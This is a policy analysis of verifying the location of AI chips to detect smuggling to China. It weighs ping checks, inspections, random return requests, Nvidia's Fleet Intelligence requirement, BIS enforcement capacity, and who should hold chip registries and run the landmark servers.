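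The other important assumption is how many smugglers can beat the check. If a cheap method let every chip in Shenzhen pass as one in Malaysia, pings would detect no smuggling, however much was spent on them. Running 10 million scenarios guards against picking one convenient set of inputs, but it can't correct an assumption they all share. Nobody has published a trial against determined cheats, so any figure for their success rate is a judgement. The share of chips able to take part also matters, because a network that can check only Blackwells costs about as much as one that can also check H100s.

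Location checks could deter smuggling as well as detect it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that having to spend money on getting round the checks would deter some smugglers, though nobody can know how many. According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which leaves roughly $15,000 to $30,000 per chip to cover evasion and other expenses. Evasion costs of $1,000 per chip would barely affect the trade, but costs of $50,000 would end most of it.

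### What a location check can't see

A chip packed in a crate can't respond to a ping, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method reveals little between export and installation. This is a serious gap, since Transformer reported that investigations had typically found smuggling taking place in transit, along established trade routes. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them on to China, after which the shell company disappears.

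Chips that follow this route may never run in Malaysia, in which case a landmark server in Singapore would have no fast reply to compare with a later slow one. The first sign of trouble would be that the chips had not reported by the date they were expected to be working, and this would be a sign only if someone had recorded that date.

After the chips reach China, their new owner can also use a firewall to block the landmarks' messages. Unlike a geofence, a location check doesn't disable the chips, so a company can train an AI model on them without answering a single ping. If failing to respond has no consequences, the smuggler doesn't need to extract a key or build a faster link to China.

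The third gap is that location checks would not catch a Chinese company renting chips remotely, because the chips stay where they should be. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals by other means. Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of its estimates because no chips cross China's border and most such rentals were legal when it did the calculation.

Megaspeed shows that both problems can occur in one company. According to McGuire, Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, committed to being Megaspeed's anchor customer. Location checks might have revealed that 50,000 GPUs were missing, but they would have found nothing wrong with the GPUs that stayed in Malaysia, whoever was using them.

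### When a chip stops replying

A chip that stops responding to location checks still gives investigators useful evidence. If a chip responded from Kuala Lumpur every day until 3 March and then stopped, it could have broken down, lost its connection, been switched off or been moved. Investigators can't tell which from the landmark's data, but they have the chip's serial number, its last known location and the date it last responded. With sales records, they can use the serial number to identify the exporter and the companies that handled the chip afterwards. AI Frontiers argues that an early signal of this kind would be valuable even if the check were not fully secure, because BIS could act faster and concentrate on the most likely cases.

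Most chips that stopped responding to location checks would do so for reasons other than smuggling. At the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff replaced 0.45 per cent of the GPUs each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults, and maintenance or network trouble would stop many more from responding for a few days.

The pattern of losses makes it easier to tell faults from smuggling. Faulty chips stop responding one at a time, at many sites, over the whole year, whereas 2,400 would stop within a week if a smuggler emptied a data centre. A rule that flagged only large groups of losses would catch that smuggler and spare most honest owners. It could miss someone who removed a few chips a month and reported them as broken, so officials would occasionally need to ask for the broken chips.

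Following up an alarm would take several steps:

1. An official or the chipmaker asks the owner what happened, and sets a deadline.
2. The owner supplies evidence, such as repair records, the failed chip itself or a new reply from a chip that has come back online.
3. If the explanation is weak, somebody visits the site and counts the chips.
4. If they are missing, investigators trace the companies that bought, sold and shipped them, and BIS warns other sellers.

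The process depends on a list of which chips should be where. Without one, nobody can know that a chip in a warehouse is overdue for a location check, and an owner whose chips don't respond can claim to have sold them last month. Such a list would also help close the gap in checks while chips are in transit. If an importer had to register 2,400 chips and bring them online within 60 days, a shell company would have two months to disappear rather than unlimited time. It could still get the chips to China in those two months, but perhaps could not place a second order.

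### Other ways to find a missing chip

Avellar and Grunewald set out several alternatives in September 2026 and rated how hard each would be for three kinds of adversary to evade: state-backed organisations, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers that exist to supply forbidden customers. A "high" rating means all three would find it difficult. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results, and Grunewald works for the institute that developed much of the case for location checks.

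| Method | Effectiveness | How intrusive it is | Can it find a chip in a warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Only on paper |
| Closer vetting of customers | Medium | Not invasive | No, it comes before the sale |
| Video checks with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup | Yes, if cameras cover the warehouse |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Yes |
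| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Yes |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Ping-based verification | High | Not invasive | No |

The last column, which is not part of their ratings, shows why pings and inspections work better together. Pings can cover every installed chip at little cost, and inspectors can open crates to check chips that aren't installed.

On-site inspections have weaknesses besides their cost. Inspectors need to know how many chips a site should contain, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show total shipments to a customer, not its current stock. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro did so with dummy servers. Powering up machines can expose such a trick, but it takes more time and skill than reading labels.

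Inspectors can also check every declared site and still miss an undeclared one. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For the same reason, Avellar and Grunewald want any inspections of data centres to be part of a larger system.

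Fixed cameras cost less to operate than repeated visits. Nuclear inspectors already use them in tamper-evident housings, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to fool both. This setup seems excessive for most data centres, which may contain tens of thousands of chips that technicians handle all the time. Tours directed by an auditor are more practical where there is already reason for suspicion.

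Random return requests, in which an owner must quickly mail chosen chips to an American embassy, deserve more attention than they have had in Washington. If a fraction *m* of the owner's chips is missing, the chance that a request for *n* of them includes at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

About 37 per cent of Megaspeed's GPUs were unaccounted for. If they had really left the country, a request to see five GPUs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing GPU. If only 1 per cent were missing, the official would need to request about 230 for the same chance. The method can therefore detect large-scale smuggling with few requests, but it is poor at detecting smuggling on a small scale. It also works on older chips that cannot produce a digital signature, although the embassy then has to rely on labels and physical examination.

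Owners might resent taking working chips out of expensive machines, but BIS could lend them replacements from a reserve, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Better vetting could have stopped some chips from leaving. According to McGuire, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singaporean company took over its ownership. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A seller could have found this odd without any location check. But a better-prepared front company would have a plausible history and a real office, and vetting can't detect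 what happens to chips after delivery.

Avellar and Grunewald propose combining the methods, with pings running all the time, video checks at intervals, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. Hidden trackers could follow suspicious shipments before the chips are installed. CSET recommends something close to this. The reasoning doesn't depend much on the exact cost of any one method, because investigators can use a cheap check that covers nearly everything to decide where to use the expensive ones.

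### Who would follow the leads

BIS would have to do much of this work. Grunewald and Fist attribute about $55 million of its $191 million budget for 2025 to enforcing export controls. They estimate that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House requested $313 million for the agency for fiscal 2026 and $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say $450 million would still not be enough to solve the agency's problems, and they also describe its technology as outdated.

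Hiring investigators takes time, even with funding. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice about an April Bloomberg article, mentions staffing shortages and licensing delays at BIS. BIS now also has to process licences for five more countries.

The quality of the leads therefore matters as much as their number. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 foreign data centres, 20 have sent chips to China. If a location check flagged 18 of the 20, along with 5 per cent of the other 1,980, officials would have 117 alarms a year, or about 20 for each of BIS's six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia. Roughly one in seven would be real, compared with one in a hundred if officers visited sites at random. But if the check flagged 20 per cent of the other sites, there would be 414 alarms, or 69 per officer, and only about one in 23 would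 be real, so officers might stop taking them seriously.

Chipmakers could filter out many of the false alarms before BIS saw them by asking owners for an explanation and checking repair records. Fines could also pay for more investigators. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, more than BIS's whole budget for 2025. The government would still have to win those cases, and it can't collect much from a shell company that has disappeared.

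A lead also has to reach everyone who might sell to the suspect. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers.

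## Voluntary or required, and who should run the system

Nvidia could stop its own sales to Megaspeed, but it could not make other sellers do the same. Voluntary location software has a similar limit, because the customers who most need checking can decline to install it. A company planning to ship its servers to China has no reason to install a program that might reveal their location.

A smuggler might still install the program for a while. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company wanted inspectors to see 2,400 chips in a data centre, and a few weeks of good readings on Nvidia's dashboard would have made the pretence more convincing. The smuggler could then have cancelled the enrolment before packing the servers. Customers are free to leave an optional service, so Nvidia would have had little ground for demanding an explanation. If the service were compulsory, cancelling would break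 a rule, and somebody could act on it.

### Would unmonitored chips stand out?

A defender of voluntary software could reply that it would help even if smugglers didn't install it. If nearly every honest company did, the few companies that refused would stand out, and investigators could start with them.

Megaspeed's case gives this some support. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 because of concerns that arose during inspections of its data centres. Mollman reported him saying that Nvidia had the impression Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the boxes. That impression was enough to end the sales, although Huang still says he believes Megaspeed diverted nothing to China. But Megaspeed seemed to be resisting an inspection already under way, and declining optional software is much weaker evidence if most honest customers decline it too.

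Take the same hypothetical 2,000 foreign data centres, 20 of which have sent chips to China, and assume that none of the 20 uses the software. The value of the clue depends on how many of the 1,980 honest ones enrol:

| Honest data centres that enrol | Honest ones left outside | Smugglers among all those outside |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1,881 | 1 in 95 |
| 50 per cent | 990 | 1 in 50 |
| 90 per cent | 198 | 1 in 11 |
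| 99 per cent | 20 | 1 in 2 |

If half of the honest sites join and smugglers don't, a site outside the scheme has only twice the odds of being a smuggler's as a site picked at random. About 94 per cent of honest sites would have to join before staying out was as good a clue as the location check in the earlier example, where about one in seven alarms was correct.

Investigators would also need to know which data centres had not enrolled their machines. The software lists only enrolled machines, so investigators would have to compare its list with sales records, which may not track chips past the first distributor.

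Nvidia appears to be far from 94 per cent. It announced in November that over 100,000 data-centre GPUs were covered, but did not say how many of these were abroad or how many of its AI chips were in use abroad in total. Nobody can calculate the share properly without that total, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimates make it possible to set an upper limit.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If these are all Nvidia chips still in use, none is enrolled, and all 100,000 enrolled GPUs are abroad, then enrolled chips would make up 18 per cent of the combined 566,000. The share would be 32 per cent at the low end of Epoch AI's range (211,000 smuggled chips) and 8 per cent at the high end (1,086,000).

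Even these figures are too high, because they leave out every legally exported chip whose owner hasn't enrolled it. Nvidia sells data-centre GPUs by the million. If 2 million to 5 million were in use abroad, which is an unsourced assumption, the software would cover only 2 to 5 per cent of them, so it would be normal for a chip to be unmonitored.

Coverage could rise quickly if customers benefited from installing the software. Richard Rudometkin's company would install it to get orders approved in Malaysia, and BIS could offer buyers faster licences in return for installing it. The software would remain optional, but refusing it would be more suspicious because honest buyers would have a reason to accept.

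### Making it a condition of sale

In November 2026 Nvidia adopted a policy between voluntary software and a legal requirement. Early that month Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. A provider could do without official partner status much more easily than without Nvidia's chips.

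As their supplier, Nvidia also told data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report described by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Location software cannot check whether a partner obeys, so somebody would have to examine the partner's customer accounts.

Requiring neoclouds to use the software puts it where the risk is high and spares universities and hospitals the trouble. But the requirement depends on what kind of company the buyer is, so a chip can fall outside it in several ways.

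The most important is resale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through resellers supplied by a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world. Nvidia could reach much of this network by writing the software requirement into its contracts with the distributors and making them pass it on, but it did not say whether it would. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped supplying it, so a requirement that binds only direct buyers would not cover a company supplied that way.

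Chips that customers already have are harder to enrol. Nvidia can tell a neocloud to enrol its old machines before it gets new ones, but this won't work on a company that isn't planning another order. Nvidia's requirement, as worded, also doesn't cover an American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia or anyone buying AI chips from AMD. The Chip Security Act would apply to every American designer's chips, although Commerce could accept audits or company statements instead of software.

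Nvidia can also withdraw the condition whenever it likes, whereas a law would be much harder to drop quietly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, points out that Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang was due to face Congress. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc calls the overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. A policy that Nvidia adopted under political pressure may not outlast that pressure, and a competitor willing to sell without conditions would give Nvidia a reason to relax its own.

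### If a customer stops reporting

Nvidia named no penalty for a neocloud that cancels its enrolment. Nvidia says it cannot switch the chips off remotely, so the obvious penalty is to refuse further sales, as it did with Megaspeed. It could also end the neocloud's partner status and stop providing repairs and technical support.

A neocloud that buys new chips every year would take these threats seriously, but a shell company that plans one large order would not. Nvidia could deter the shell company by requiring a deposit and returning it after, say, three years of satisfactory reports. To remove the profit from smuggling, the deposit would have to match the $15,000 to $30,000 per chip that Chinese buyers pay above the manufacturer's price, or $36 million to $72 million on an order of 2,400 chips. Honest buyers would have to tie up the same sums, which is probably too much to ask of any but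 the riskiest new customers.

BIS can impose stronger penalties than any seller. If it made location reports a condition of an export licence, a customer who stopped reporting would be breaking American export rules. Avellar and Grunewald note that these rules apply to the goods wherever they go, so they bind foreign resellers too. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company, while criminal cases need an indictment from the Justice Department and usually an extradition. By putting the company on the Entity List, BIS can also direct every seller to stop supplying it. Nvidia's private "do not sell" list, which included Megaspeed, did not reach every seller.

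A milder first step would be to hold new deliveries until the customer had explained the silence and fixed any fault. This would limit how many more chips a dishonest customer could receive before anyone visited, and a week's delay would do little harm to an honest one.

### Who keeps the list and runs the servers

Any system needs someone to keep a record of where each chip should be and someone to run the landmark servers. CSET's researchers would divide these jobs differently from Avellar and Grunewald, and neither proposal matches Nvidia's current service.

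| Arrangement | Who records where chips should be | Who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | The customer names each machine's zone | Nvidia |
| CSET | A single party, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties | A third party certified by BIS |
| Avellar and Grunewald | BIS, in a central registry | The chipmakers |

CSET recommends a flexible trial and would also centralise responsibility for reporting misplaced chips. One party would know where each chip was supposed to be, check its location and report it if it was elsewhere, even after the chip had been sold several times. CSET says this would make noncompliance less likely.

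The advantage of a central party is clearest when a company disappears. Suppose a server builder sells to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to a reseller in Malaysia, which sells to a shell company. If each seller must track only its own buyer, the record ends when the shell company closes its office. A central party would still know where the chip should be and when it last replied.

But that party has to be told about each sale. A rule could keep the seller responsible for the chips until the new owner registers, even if the seller simply forgot to report the sale. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every re-exporter and foreign government would cooperate with a registry. Current US rules don't require most exporters to keep inventories of the chips at a site. But data centres with "validated end user" status, which lets approved sites receive chips without a separate licence for each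 shipment, already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so BIS has a model it could extend.

### The seller's conflict of interest

CSET wants a certified third party to run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker running these servers would have a conflict because every failed check casts doubt on a customer, and the chipmaker may lose a sale by acting on it.

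The law adds to the problem. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they *know* that seller intends to divert them. BIS guidance forbids companies to "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information, and warning signs create a duty to ask questions. Even so, a chipmaker that ran the checks would collect evidence that could make it liable.

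Huang's testimony shows how much can depend on a seller's own judgement. According to Mollman, Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them to China or would do so. Nvidia had been worried enough about Megaspeed to stop supplying it, yet Huang told Elizabeth Warren he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Both statements may be sincere. But if Nvidia ran the verification system alone, it would decide whether to report a suspicious reading, and officials might never see the reading.

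An outside operator would have no chips to sell, and it could use one network for every brand. AMD would have good reason to object if its customers' locations went to Nvidia. The most expensive landmark network would cost $12.5 million a year, or about $6 per chip if it checked 2 million chips. Chipmakers could collect the fee with the sale price and pay it into a common fund, so no customer could shop around for a lenient operator.

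The chipmakers would still have to help, because only Nvidia can sign firmware for Nvidia's chips, and the operator would need Nvidia's certificates to recognise a genuine reply. BIS could test the operator by registering a few of its own chips as located in Malaysia, keeping them somewhere else and checking whether the operator reported them.

### Private auditors, or the chipmakers themselves

Because BIS is short of staff, Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors, who could carry out inspections, direct video tours and trace export documents. No such accreditation system exists yet. They also propose that BIS build an online platform for the evidence, with software to review much of the paperwork automatically.

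Auditors can do things that a server operator can't, such as open a crate or question a site manager. A seller could write an auditor's right of entry into a sales contract, whereas BIS may need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a building or obtain a company's records. But if exporters choose and pay their auditors, a lenient firm may win more business than a strict one, a familiar problem in financial auditing. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and withdrawing accreditation from any that failed to detect a staged inspection like the one alleged in the Super Micro case.

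For the pings, however, Avellar and Grunewald would let chipmakers set up the landmark servers, and exporters or chip users would start a check when BIS asked for one. This would be quicker to arrange, because the chipmakers have to write the firmware anyway. Letting owners start the checks would not help them hide a chip in Shenzhen, because its reply would still arrive too late. But BIS would have to ask for checks often, or a smuggler could pass one and have months to move the chips before the next.

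The Heritage Foundation argues more generally that companies should choose the method that suits them and carry the main responsibility, while Commerce keeps the power to require further mechanisms. This would give the industry autonomy over the process while keeping it accountable for the result. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, likewise says a strength of the Chip Security Act is that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are.

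Chipmakers know their products and already deal with the customers, and some foreign buyers may prefer a familiar supplier to an operator that answers to the US government. These are good reasons to let chipmakers build the system and run it during a trial, but weaker reasons to let them judge their own customers permanently, because accountability requires that someone else can see the results.

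### Who sees the data and who reports

A location system needs far less information than Fleet Intelligence collects. Its operator needs the chip's identity and permitted location, and the time and result of each check. The operator doesn't need the power, temperature and error readings that Nvidia uses for maintenance, so the two services could keep separate records.

Even that small record would be sensitive, because it would show how many chips each company had and roughly where. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to see it. The operator could limit the risk by showing customers only their own entries and sending BIS only the failures that remained unexplained after a deadline. Officials investigating a particular company could ask for more. This arrangement would give officials less information than the full register of chips and users that the June amendment would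 let Commerce keep, but it should be enough to start an inquiry.

Whoever receives the readings should have the duty to report. The 2025 bill gave that duty to licence holders with credible information, which might leave out the company running the servers. Under CSET's plan, the central party would report, and could do so automatically once the deadline passed, without first deciding whether it believed the customer.
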